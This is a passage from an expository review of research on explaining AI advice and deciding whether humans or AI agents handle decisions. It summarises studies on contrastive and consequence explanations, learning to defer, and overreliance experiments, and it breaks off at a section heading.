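A commander who reads this list can see that the agent treats the decision as less sensitive when a fire is nearby, which she may find odd. In the equation for locating the fire source, one person in the building adds more to the score (3.76) than several people do (3.26). The equations summarise people's ratings, which she may disagree with.

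However, both agents would display the same list, even though one hands the decision over and the other keeps it. The list explains the score, but the allocation also depends on the threshold. To explain the allocation, the agent would have to add that it hands over any decision that scores above 3.5, and that the designers chose this number because people on average became uncomfortable at 4.2. The commander could then object that she is more or less comfortable than the average rater. Verhagen and colleagues accept that the 4.2 is subjective, since nobody has an objective standard for when a person should make a moral decision.

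#### Contrastive explanations

Wu (2024), in *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, a bachelor's thesis, added contrastive explanations to a robot of this kind. The program searches through combinations of changed features until it finds one that would have put the decision in other hands. For the 30-minute case, the cautious agent's explanation could be:

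> You decide about this rescue because the building may collapse in 30 minutes and the temperature is above the safety threshold. If there were 50 minutes left, or if the temperature were below the threshold, I would decide.

The more autonomous agent could explain that it is keeping the decision but would hand it over if only 19 minutes were left before collapse. This is more useful to the commander than the feature list because the time left only decreases, so she knows that if nothing else changes, she will have to start making these decisions herself in 11 minutes.

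As with advice, several contrasts may be true at once. The more autonomous agent would also hand the decision over with 29 minutes left if the fire were further from the victim. This contrast changes the time less but changes two features instead of one, so the designers have to choose which kind of change counts as nearest.

#### Consequence explanations

A consequence explanation lists the good and bad outcomes that each option could have. Verhagen and colleagues wrote theirs by hand before the experiment, using their knowledge of the tasks. For the rescue decision, it might look like this:

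| Option | Possible good outcome | Possible bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Send firefighters in | They bring the victim out alive | The heat or a collapse injures or kills them |
| Keep firefighters out | No firefighter comes to harm | The victim dies |

This table gives the commander a basis for judging whether she should make the decision herself. Nothing in it depends on the agent's equation or threshold. The table would be the same with 60 minutes left as with 15, and whether the agent kept the decision or handed it over, so it cannot show her that the agent has scored a situation wrongly.

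The argument for consequence explanations comes from moral philosophy. On many accounts, people are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it, so someone who supervises an agent needs to know what its decisions may lead to. Verhagen and colleagues expected consequence explanations to support moral awareness best, and participants took back more decisions from the agents when they saw consequences than when they saw feature contributions.

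The method also has weaknesses. Whoever writes the list decides which outcomes to include and how to word them, which may bias the decision. The list in the example gives no probabilities, although a collapse is a much greater danger with 15 minutes left than with 60. As Verhagen and colleagues note, the approach is also close to utilitarianism, which judges actions by their outcomes. If a commander thinks she owes a special duty to her own crew, the list leaves that out. Writing the outcomes by hand is practical only when the designers know in advance which decisions will come up. Otherwise the agent has to predict the outcomes itself, and its predictions may be wrong.

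#### Explaining the whole policy

All three types explain one allocation at a time, which takes up the commander's time during the fire. For some decisions, the agent could explain its whole policy beforehand. The equation for choosing between searching and firefighting starts at 0.37 and adds 4.63 if one person is inside, 4.65 if several are, and 3.74 if the number is unknown. The other features together add at most 0.69 in the simulation. The score is therefore above 5.0 if anyone is known to be inside, between 4.1 and 4.8 if the number is unknown, and below 1.1 if the building is empty.

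One sentence can describe how the more autonomous agent always assigns this decision: the commander chooses the tactic whenever people are known to be inside. The cautious agent leaves the choice to her unless the building is known to be empty. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that future work should explain an agent's overall behaviour as well as single cases.

### Relative competence

An agent can also pass a case on because the person is more likely to get it right. Learning to defer is a family of methods in which a model learns from examples when to do this. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state the rule that minimises errors:

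defer if P(the person is right, given the case) ≥ P(the most likely option is correct, given the case)

If the agent is 78% sure that a patient belongs on the ward and the doctor would place such patients correctly 83% of the time, the doctor decides because she is more likely to be right. To learn when to defer, the model needs training data that include both the correct answer and the person's answer for each case. In the standard method, the model has one output for each option and an extra one for deferral. Training raises the deferral output on cases the person got right, and the model defers whenever this output is the highest.

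This rule is difficult to explain in a particular case. A high deferral output shows that people did well on similar cases, but not why. The doctor may be better because she can see something that is not among the agent's inputs, such as how the patient looks, and a list of feature contributions cannot include that.

The agent's estimate of the doctor is also hard to check. Its own confidence can be compared with its results, but when it keeps a case, the doctor gives no answer, so nobody learns whether she would have been right. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) notes the same problem for systems that choose among several experts. An agent that underestimates the doctor will send her few cases and collect little evidence to correct its estimate. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback. To be honest about such a case, the agent would have to tell the doctor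 that it is deferring to her to measure how well she does, and she may not welcome that when she is busy.

People's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly identified, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If the doctor's accuracy fell similarly, from 83% to 72%, the agent in the example would give her the patient at eight o'clock and keep an identical patient at noon. An explanation that mentioned only the patient would leave out the change in her accuracy, which caused the different decisions.

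Mou and colleagues built a system that accounts for such changes by using a case's position in the working session and whether the person's recent answers were right. With simulated experts modelled on three real image annotators, it was between 0.9 and 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a system that did not account for time. When the researchers withheld all feedback about the expert's answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points, so most of the gain came from the pattern learned in training. Feedback became more valuable when the simulated expert departed from that pattern. If such a system did not assign a scan to a radiologist at noon, the true reason would often be that her accuracy usually drops by then, even if she was wide awake that day.

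No real clinicians have worked with the system. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use its records to monitor individual workers, and they recommend using the records only for deferral and letting experts override the system. But the doctor needs to see her own record to check the agent's estimate of her, so the system has to keep the information that makes monitoring possible.

### Plain-language rules about where a model is reliable

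A system can teach people when to rely on it instead of deciding who takes each case. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that learns rules for when to rely on the AI from data and puts them into words. The person still makes every decision and chooses each time whether to use or ignore the AI's answer.

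The method uses a record of how people answered alone, how the AI answered, and when people chose to rely on it. It represents each case as a point in a space where similar cases are close together, then searches for regions where people would make fewer mistakes if they changed when they rely on the AI. For example, they may be ignoring the AI on a kind of case it handles better than they do. Each region must be large enough to matter, and the same advice must hold for most of the cases in it.

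A language model then writes a description of the region based on 15 cases from inside it and 5 from outside. The program finds the case outside that best fits the description and the case inside that fits it worst, and the language model uses these counterexamples to revise its text. In one example, the region consisted of pictures of highways at night without cars. The first description did not mention that there were no cars, because captions rarely mention what is absent. After two revisions, the description was "a clear and uncongested highway during the night".

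People learn the rules in a short course. For each rule, they try an example and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description of the region, the recommendation, how well people and the AI perform there, and more examples. Mozannar and colleagues supplied the descriptions because participants in an earlier study had to work them out from examples, and only half did so accurately.

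The researchers tested the course on two tasks. In one, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred pictures of roads. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, which added a one-sentence explanation to each answer. Some participants also saw the relevant rule on screen while they worked. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
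|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after the course | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI, after the course, with rules on screen | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Person with AI, no course, with rules on screen | 81.4 | 69.8 |

On the traffic-light task, the course raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with using the AI without training. This was the only statistically significant gain from any form of the rules. With the course, the team was also more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. All participants had already received a summary of the AI's accuracy, so the gain was in addition to any benefit from that summary.

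The course made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues think people could already tell from GPT-3.5's explanations when to be careful, because the explanations often included warnings that the answer was uncertain. The AI also outperformed the participants by so much that they had less to learn about when to ignore it.

Showing rules during the task did not help either. On the traffic-light task, participants who had taken the course chose the AI's answer 25.5% of the time without rules on the screen and 66.5% with them, but they were less accurate with the rules. On the exam questions, people who saw the rules without taking the course took about six seconds longer per question and did somewhat worse than those who used the AI without rules.

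The rules may also describe the AI inaccurately. In a separate test, the researchers simulated people and AIs with strengths they had defined themselves, then checked whether the method recovered those strengths. The regions it found scored 0.02 for road pictures and 0.17 for exam questions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. A rule can therefore improve decisions without accurately marking where the AI does well, and a person who takes it literally may apply it to the wrong cases.

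### Cost and fairness

Asking the doctor takes up her time, even when she is more likely to be right. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* adds a penalty for consulting an expert to the penalty for the expert's errors, so the agent passes a case on only if the expected improvement outweighs the consultation penalty. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies experts with limited capacity, where the penalty for deferring depends on the state of the system. Such an agent might decide a patient's case itself when the doctor has a long queue and pass on an identical case when she is free. Its explanation has to mention the queue, and the doctor can then object if she thinks the case is worth the wait.

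When several people share the work, a person given a task may also ask why it didn't go to someone else. *'Why didn't you allocate this task to them?'* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) presents an allocator that can answer this question. It divides tasks among people and does none of them itself. It knows how burdensome each task is for each person, while the people know this about themselves but have only a rough idea of it for everyone else.

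Suppose that a doctor and her colleague have to divide a ward round and a pile of discharge letters. There are four ways to do it:

| Allocation | Doctor's hours | Colleague's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor does the round, colleague the letters | 2 | 3 |
| Doctor does the letters, colleague the round | 5 | 4 |
| Doctor does both | 7 | 0 |
| Colleague does both | 0 | 7 |

The allocator simulates a negotiation in which it makes the first offer and the others then take turns. Each party offers the remaining allocation that is best for itself, and the others accept unless they expect to do better by refusing. The allocator works out what they would expect by reasoning backwards from the last possible offer, a standard technique in game theory.

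In this example, the allocator first offers the allocation with the lowest total, in which the doctor does the round. If she refused, she would propose that her colleague do both jobs, and he would refuse. He would then propose that she do both, and she would refuse. That would leave only the second row, which is worse for both of them than the first offer, so they accept the first offer at once. The allocator proposes this outcome to the real people without making them negotiate.

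The doctor may still object and ask why her colleague can't do both jobs, perhaps because she thinks he is faster than he is. The allocator replies by running the negotiation again from her proposal, using the time each job really takes each of them and leaving out the original allocation. Her colleague would refuse, because both jobs would take him 7 hours. He would suggest that she do both, which she would refuse. They would end up with her writing the letters, which would take her 5 hours instead of the 2 she has now.

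Zahedi and colleagues give a proof sketch that such a reply exists for every objection. They describe the reply as revealing the minimum about other people's costs, but do not prove that it is the shortest reply that would work. In the example with two tasks, the doctor learns exactly how fast her colleague is at each. The reply leaves more undisclosed in larger problems. In their own example, two people can divide five projects in 32 ways, and the reply to one objection takes only three steps.

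This kind of explanation is faithful by design, because the allocator uses the same procedure to choose the allocation and to defend it. The method assumes that the allocator knows the costs, so the explanation can still be wrong if those costs are wrong. The allocation is "fair" only in the sense that nobody could get a lower-cost one that the others would accept, which Zahedi and colleagues distinguish from social fairness.

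They tested the allocator with students who imagined themselves in a team. In one study, 38 students considered two scenarios: a sous-chef sharing three cooking tasks with a chef, and a senior student sharing five parts of a class project with a junior one. In the other, 40 graduate students considered how two researchers should divide the work on a paper. In all three scenarios, a majority judged the proposed allocation fair.

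In the first study, participants who preferred a different allocation rated three replies from 1 to 5. The first only asserted that the others would not accept the participant's proposal and that the proposal would not ensure good results. The second listed everyone's costs for every allocation. The third was the simulated negotiation.

| Reply | Cooking: understandable | Cooking: convincing | Class project: understandable | Class project: convincing |
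|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| All costs | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Simulated negotiation | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The full list of costs was as convincing as the negotiation with three tasks, but with five tasks the negotiation was more convincing and harder to understand than either alternative. The bare assertion was easy to understand but persuaded few people, so asking whether people understand an explanation is not enough to evaluate it. These ratings come from small groups, at most 18 of the 38 participants in each scenario, because most participants accepted the allocation. Participants in the second study saw only the negotiation and found it understandable and moderately convincing.

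Zahedi and colleagues also simulated how long the allocator's replies become when people misjudge how hard tasks are for their colleagues. People who overestimate the difficulty rarely object, because they expect the colleague to refuse any change. Those who underestimate it object more often and need longer replies, although the longest reply took 8 of a possible 31 steps.

To use this method between a doctor and an agent, the designers would have to express the costs of both on the same scale. The doctor's costs are mainly time and effort, while the agent's are mainly the harm its mistakes could do to patients. The designers would therefore have to decide how many minutes of the doctor's time a given risk to a patient is worth, which is a moral question. An explanation based on the total cost would hide their decision unless it stated how they weighed her time against that risk.

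## Experiments on explained advice from predictive models

Researchers measure the effect of an explanation by giving two groups of people the same cases and the same AI advice, but showing the explanation to only one group. In the fullest version of this design, people answer both before and after seeing the advice, which is necessary to calculate Schemmer and colleagues' two reliance rates. Many other experiments show the advice together with the case.

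Because both groups get the same advice with the same mistakes, a difference between them that is too large for chance must come from the explanation. Researchers usually control the AI's error rate by selecting the cases or simulating the AI. But the participants in these controlled experiments are mostly online workers who earn a few dollars for 10 to 20 minutes of work on an unfamiliar task. Their mistakes harm nobody, and they stop before they can learn how the AI tends to behave. Such an experiment would miss the benefit of an explanation that began to help a doctor only after a month with an agent.

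The experiments in this section all concern advice. In none of them does the AI propose who should decide.

### Explanations compared with confidence scores

By 2020, many papers had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight such results and found that in every one, the AI alone would have done better than the people it advised. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time by themselves and 75% with explained advice, but the AI was right 87% of the time. When an AI is that much better than the person, an explanation can raise accuracy just by persuading people to agree with the AI more often.

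Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions of the kind used in US law school admissions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and analysed data from about 100 in each condition. People who classified reviews earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

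Everyone who received advice also saw how confident the AI was, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the software highlighted the words that contributed to the AI's answer. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each option.

All the teams were more accurate than people alone or the AI alone, but explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, people who saw the AI's advice and confidence 89%, and people who also saw an explanation of its answer 88%. Overall accuracy combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong.

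Participants could probably already get most of the useful information from the AI's confidence. The AI misjudged 8 of the 50 reviews in each set, and 7 of those 8 were among the 25 it was less confident about, so participants could look for most of its mistakes by reading those 25 more carefully. The logic questions had a different problem. Every option came with a supporting argument, so wrong advice was well argued too.

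Two attempts to improve the explanations did not raise people's final accuracy. In the first, the researchers showed arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with doubtful advice, but were no more accurate. In the second, a researcher picked the highlighted phrases instead of the software. People liked these hand-picked explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

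Book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge the reviews that the AI got wrong correctly by themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that a few obvious mistakes taught participants to discount the advice. Participants had a chance to notice these mistakes because they learned after each review whether they had been right. Many other experiments don't give this feedback.

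### Making people think before they follow

People may also ignore the content of explanations and form only a general impression of how competent the AI is. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people engage with each explanation. For each pictured meal, their 199 participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the pictures. It explained each suggested replacement by estimating how much carbohydrate it would cut and how similar the flavours were.

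Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation right away. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues call such steps cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a pause can interrupt a hasty diagnosis. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice after a forcing step |
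|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people better at handling wrong advice, although they still did much worse on those pictures than people who had no AI. It did not improve their overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with a forcing step and 72% without one. The AI was right on three quarters of the pictures, so this 5-point loss almost cancelled the 19-point gain on the remaining quarter. With a less accurate AI, the same change in behaviour would have raised overall accuracy.

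Everyone who saw advice also saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the explanations. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the results do not support answering first over the other two.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the benefit was uneven. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who got both the removal and the replacement right rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy mental effort. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

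### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they would gain by it, so overreliance is not an inevitable flaw in human thinking. An explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes checking the AI's advice much easier than doing the task. In many earlier experiments, explanations did not make checking much easier. For example, reading an AI's argument about a passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

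The researchers tested this with mazes, whose difficulty they could adjust. Participants had to say which of four exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a line showing the AI's route, and whenever the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn route reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no detectable difference in small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) ones. In the second study, 170 more people received the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". They followed wrong advice more often than people who saw the drawn route, and about as often as people who had no explanation. Since the drawing and the directions describe the same route, the difference must have come from how easy they were to check. The result is also evidence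 against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust.

Another 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer. They relied less on wrong advice when the bonus was larger, so low pay may cause some of the overreliance seen in the other experiments.

In a small exploratory study, the researchers coloured the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to agree with an AI when they know it is wrong. But software that can colour the illegal part of a route can already detect that the answer is wrong, so it could withhold the answer. Even the plain line was unusually helpful because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, whereas real systems also give wrong answers for reasons that look sound.

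Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express similar reasoning in a formula. Suppose a right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working out an answer takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P(AI) and the person with probability P(H), then:

value of accepting = γ × P(AI) − β × (1 − P(AI))

value of working it out = γ × P(H) − β × (1 − P(H)) − λ

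Accepting the advice is at least as good whenever:

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a right answer earns 6 cents, a wrong one costs nothing, and a person would pay 1 cent to avoid the effort of working out the answer. If they would be right 85% of the time on their own, they do better by accepting any advice that has at least a 68% chance of being right. Overreliance can therefore be rational even for a person who knows both probabilities. A doctor has far more at stake than 6 cents, but she also has more reason to avoid the effort when the waiting room is full, and a mistake would harm the patient more than her.

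The formula includes only two options, accepting the advice or starting from scratch. An explanation that is easy to check adds a third option, using the explanation to check the advice, which is why the line helped in the large mazes.

### Paying for independent work

If effort is the problem, an employer could pay a bonus for right answers that people work out themselves, as Holstein and colleagues propose. In their model, a bonus of λ / P(H) exactly cancels the cost of the effort. They tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. For each picture, participants saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence, without an explanation, then chose whether to accept the answer or solve the picture themselves. Because participants decided who would handle each picture, this experiment is closer to allocation than the others.

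There were three pay schemes with the same maximum of £1.80:

| | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it oneself | None | 3p on every picture | 6p where the AI was less confident |
| AI answers accepted without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses sharply reduced reliance but barely changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point accuracy gain from the targeted bonus as statistically significant, with a t value of 5.04. With 60 people in each group, their reported effect size (d = 0.09) would normally give a t value of about 0.5, so the gain is unproven. The same doubt applies to a gain of about 7 points on the pictures that people usually judge better than the AI. It does not apply to the drop in reliance, which is large enough to be credible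 despite the discrepancy.

The flat bonus also led some participants to cheat by choosing to solve a picture themselves and then entering the AI's answer. After choosing to solve a picture, participants entered the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% under standard pay. Some of these matches must have been honest agreement, but participants also wrote that they did it for the money. The targeted bonus reduced cheating, but people found the work more demanding, finished fewer pictures, and became less willing to accept advice even where the AI was more accurate than they were.

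### Whether the person can verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a general theory that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Most explanations describe how the AI arrived at its answer, which usually does not show whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld also worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues.

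Fok compares the useful cases to computer science problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check, such as finding a route through a large maze. A quotation can make an AI's answer quick to check too. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted source, the reader can confirm it at once. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the reader cannot confirm the answer from that, because the review may end by calling the film terrible. Both explanations are highlighted text, so the type of explanation does not determine whether the reader can check the answer.

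Even a poor adviser can be useful when people can check its answers. Fok imagines an AI that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, helping a person who is right 80% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, the team is right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

On this view, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. An explanation helps a doctor if she can use it to confirm the recommendation, even when the AI made it up afterwards. An accurate list of the model's weights does not help if she cannot use it that way. Fok accepts that faithful explanations are valuable for finding faults in a model and learning over time what it can do. The tests of faithfulness described earlier therefore matter more to someone who will work with an agent for months than to someone checking one recommendation.

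The main evidence is a table of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. Fok and Weld judged that the explanation made the answer checkable in five of them, and in all five the human-AI team outperformed both the person and the AI working alone. The team did so in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also did so without explanations. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after their results were public and had no independent measure of how checkable an answer was.

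The maze experiments are a better test because they directly varied how easy the advice was to check. The drawn line helped people more than the written directions did, as the theory predicts. But in small mazes the line made no difference, even though it was just as easy to check, because the maze itself was easy. An explanation therefore has to save people effort as well as let them verify the answer.

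The meal experiment fits Fok's theory less well. Forcing steps changed how people handled wrong advice even though the explanations stayed the same, so attention matters too. But the theory is about the performance of the whole team, which did not improve.

Explanations can expose a mistake without confirming the right answer. Fok gives the example of a cancer model that points to a mark outside the lung. A doctor who notices this has good reason to distrust the model, but she must still make the diagnosis herself. She may also reject a correct diagnosis, because a model can be right for the wrong reason.

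Some answers cannot be verified when the person has to decide. No explanation can show that a prisoner will reoffend, because that depends on future events. In the triage example, the doctor cannot check in advance whether the 45-year-old will recover on the ward. She can check his age and symptoms against his record, which would reveal a wrong entry but not a bad decision about how much his age should count. An explained allocation is even harder to verify, because people may disagree about what the right allocation is.

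### When people simply agree more

Explanations can also raise accuracy without helping anyone check an answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 advertisements with advice that the language model GPT-5.1 had generated beforehand. The model had assessed each car three times, once from its photographs, once from its technical details, and once from both.

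Some participants saw only the overall verdict, and others also saw the separate verdicts on the photographs and the details. Half of each group received written explanations as well. The overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether the separate verdicts agreed or conflicted, so agreement between them did not make the advice more likely to be right.

| What participants saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions |
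|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 67% |

From the first row to the last, people accepted 9.6 points more of the right advice and rejected 8.4 points less of the wrong advice. Because the AI was right three times out of four, they came out ahead:

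0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points

Participants had become more willing to agree with the AI, which helped because the AI was usually right. If it had been right only 40% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. No group reached the 75% accuracy that the AI achieved alone.

The written explanations improved accuracy slightly, by an amount close to the limit of what the experiment could detect. They increased acceptance of correct advice without clearly reducing rejection of wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2023 experiment.

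The separate verdicts changed behaviour only when they agreed. In those cases, acceptance of right advice rose from 71% to 80%, and rejection of wrong advice fell from 38% to 25%. Mishra and colleagues think participants may have treated agreement as confirmation from two sources, even though both verdicts came from the same model and could share its errors. Participants received a fixed payment regardless of performance, so they had no financial reason to examine the verdicts closely.

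### What the averages hide

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Mishra and colleagues, who summarise this result, also cite a meta-analysis which found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further. The two findings are compatible because advice can improve a person's performance while the team still does worse than the AI alone.

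Explanations can affect accuracy in individual tasks even when their average effect is near zero. For illustration, if explanations raised accuracy by 6 points in each of the 5 checkable tasks in Fok's table and lowered it by 1 point in each of the other 24, the average gain across all 29 tasks would be 0.2 points.

Opposite effects can also cancel out within one experiment, as they did for the beer reviews. Whether the net effect is positive then depends on how often the AI is wrong, a rate the researchers often set.

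Experiments also differ in what they compare explanations with. Bansal and colleagues compared them with confidence scores, while the maze and car experiments compared them with advice alone. An explanation may add a lot to advice alone but nothing to advice that already comes with a good confidence score. The pooled result is a fair summary of the tasks researchers have studied, but most of those tasks gave people no way to verify the answer, so it is a poor guide to a new task where people can.

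### Conditions for beating both the person and the AI

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what must happen within a team for it to reach complementary performance, which they call synergy. Suppose that the person and the AI each give an answer and the person then makes a final decision. Suppose also that the person never departs from an answer on which both agree. The team's decision then differs from the AI's only when the person overrules the AI, and it differs from the person's first answer only when the person switches to the AI's. The team therefore does better than both if and only if two things are true:

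- The person overrules wrong advice more often than right advice.
- The person switches to right advice more often than to wrong advice.

The doctor in the earlier example, with a relative AI reliance of 0.8 and a relative self-reliance of 0.4, overruled wrong advice 4 times and right advice 4 times. Because the two counts were equal, the team got 80 patients right, the same number as the AI alone.

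People sometimes abandon an answer that they and the model agreed on. Campagner and colleagues extend the result to cover this case. If a team abandons shared right answers more often than it corrects shared wrong ones, its other corrections must make up the difference.

They then examined seven sets of medical data. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and made a final decision. Five of the AIs were simulated, and the ones for spinal X-rays and bowel growths were real. The first three columns of figures show accuracy, and the last two show reliance rates calculated from the published counts.

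| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Relative self-reliance | Relative AI reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Severity of colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.78 | 0.34 |
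| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The team did better than both the clinicians and the AI in the last three rows. In the first four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the team fell between them. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

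The reliance rates suggest instead that clinicians in those four tasks lost accuracy mainly by rejecting correct advice. When their initial answer was correct and the AI's advice was incorrect, they kept their answer at least 85% of the time. When they were incorrect and the AI was correct, they switched less than half the time, and only 16% of the time for knee scans. The two largest gains in accuracy came in the tasks where clinicians accepted most of the correct advice.

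These clinicians behaved very differently from the online workers who followed wrong advice about meals. This may be because of their expertise, or because every clinician had committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The data cannot separate these two effects, and Campagner and colleagues did not analyse explanations. But the difference affects what an explanation should do. An explanation that only made people agree with the AI more often would have harmed the online workers whenever the AI was wrong, but it might have helped the clinicians reading knee scans.

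## Experiments on explained advice from language models

A language model can easily write a fluent reason for any answer, and chatbots usually add one unasked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, suggest that this happens because the models are trained on people's preferences, and people prefer longer and more detailed answers. Such an explanation gives reasons to think the answer is right, but it doesn't necessarily describe how the model produced it.

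A person who gives a detailed and coherent reason shows some evidence of knowing the subject. A doctor can therefore sensibly take a colleague's diagnosis more seriously if the colleague explains it in expert terms. The same explanation from a language model is much weaker evidence, because the model can also produce one for a bad diagnosis.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT-4o to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of 48 cases, and participants' final answers matched it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and their final answers still matched it in 9. Participants felt at least as sure of those wrong answers (average confidence 6.15 out of 7) as of the right ones (5.97). In a second round, they could use follow-up prompts, such as a request to explain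 step by step. They changed only 3 of 47 answers, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

The main experiment had 308 participants, who each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Participants received advice from an invented model called Theta. The researchers had prepared its replies with ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. Half of the replies were wrong, half had an explanation, and half had links to sources, in every combination. Participants never learned whether an answer had been right.

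Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links raised acceptance of right answers by less than explanations did, and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

The links may have worked partly because they were unusually good. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and that the researchers had vetted the sources for correct information. A person who did click could therefore find the right answer even when Theta was wrong. Everyday chatbots provide less dependable sources. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation which found that replies from search engines built on language models often contained inaccurate sources and unsupported statements.

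In the main experiment, people also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was none. As an example of a contradiction, one ChatGPT response in the first study included both the claim that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and the claim that each had hosted them twice. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not added these deliberately, so some of the difference may come from other features of those three questions.

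### Length and wording

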